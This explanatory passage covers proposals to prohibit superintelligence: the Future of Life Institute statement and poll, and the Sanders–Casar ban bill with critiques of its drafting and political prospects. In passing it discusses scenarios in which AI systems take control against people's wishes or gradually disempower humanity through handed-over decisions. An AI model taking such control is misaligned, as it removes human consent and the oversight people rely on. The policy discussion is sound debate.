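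People could also secure safeguards before a handover, such as guaranteed land, food and energy. These would protect people best if someone other than the AI could enforce them, so they too depend on whether the handover can be reversed. If no one could enforce them, they would depend on the AI's values.

Teslo complains that in most visions of a handover, it is hard to see how most of humanity's consent would be obtained. A referendum would have to let people reject the handover. It wouldn't make a bad succession good, but it would at least mean that engineers hadn't decided for everyone.

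### The superintelligence statement

A call to prohibit superintelligence has drawn wide support, although people who say that nobody can stop superintelligence sometimes add that nobody will seriously try. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the call on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates also signed. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures.

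The signatories want governments to keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition would rule out a system that takes control against people's wishes, and the second would require public consent. Once both were met, people could still build superintelligence, and perhaps even hand over control on purpose. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

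The institute published an American poll at the same time. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, though the institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the poll.

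Signing takes little effort, and the companies didn't stop. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced his legislation the same day and became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

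### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the bill on 23 September. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would:

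- ban such systems permanently
- pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, or the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

Sanders has also described the bill as a matter of consent. In an announcement published by his Senate office, he argues that people throughout the world, not a handful of technology billionaires, must determine humanity's future.

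Several of the bill's critics also want limits on AI. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But he calls a permanent ban by one country "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He would rather let companies build more capable systems once they have shown an independent authority that they can control them, because this would reward safety research. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but didn't endorse the ban. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

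Marcus is right that a country which holds back alone could end up with the worst result in the game, but "guarantee" is too strong because it assumes that China would race whatever the United States did. A binding American pause might raise China's estimate of the chance that America will hold back to above two-thirds, or it might only give China time to catch up. Nobody can tell which from the bill alone, so the negotiations that its sponsors want would matter at least as much as the ban.

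The drafting is a more serious weakness. The bill would also outlaw any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and one listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this, so by their account the bill would ban systems already in use. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI. The objection to the wording is strong, but a narrower definition could answer it.

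Congress has not passed the bill. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Fortune judged it unlikely to pass. Democrats then won the November elections. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

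Sanders was still urging Congress to act in a Senate speech on 1 December. Giella reports a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Voters had also approved 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centres. Those votes don't necessarily reflect concern about that risk, because people also oppose data centres over noise, water and electricity bills, but they do show that voters can obstruct the building of AI.

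Others are seeking measures that could pass sooner. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republican votes. Such a law could close the fastest route to succession, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because companies could keep handing decisions to the AI systems they already have.
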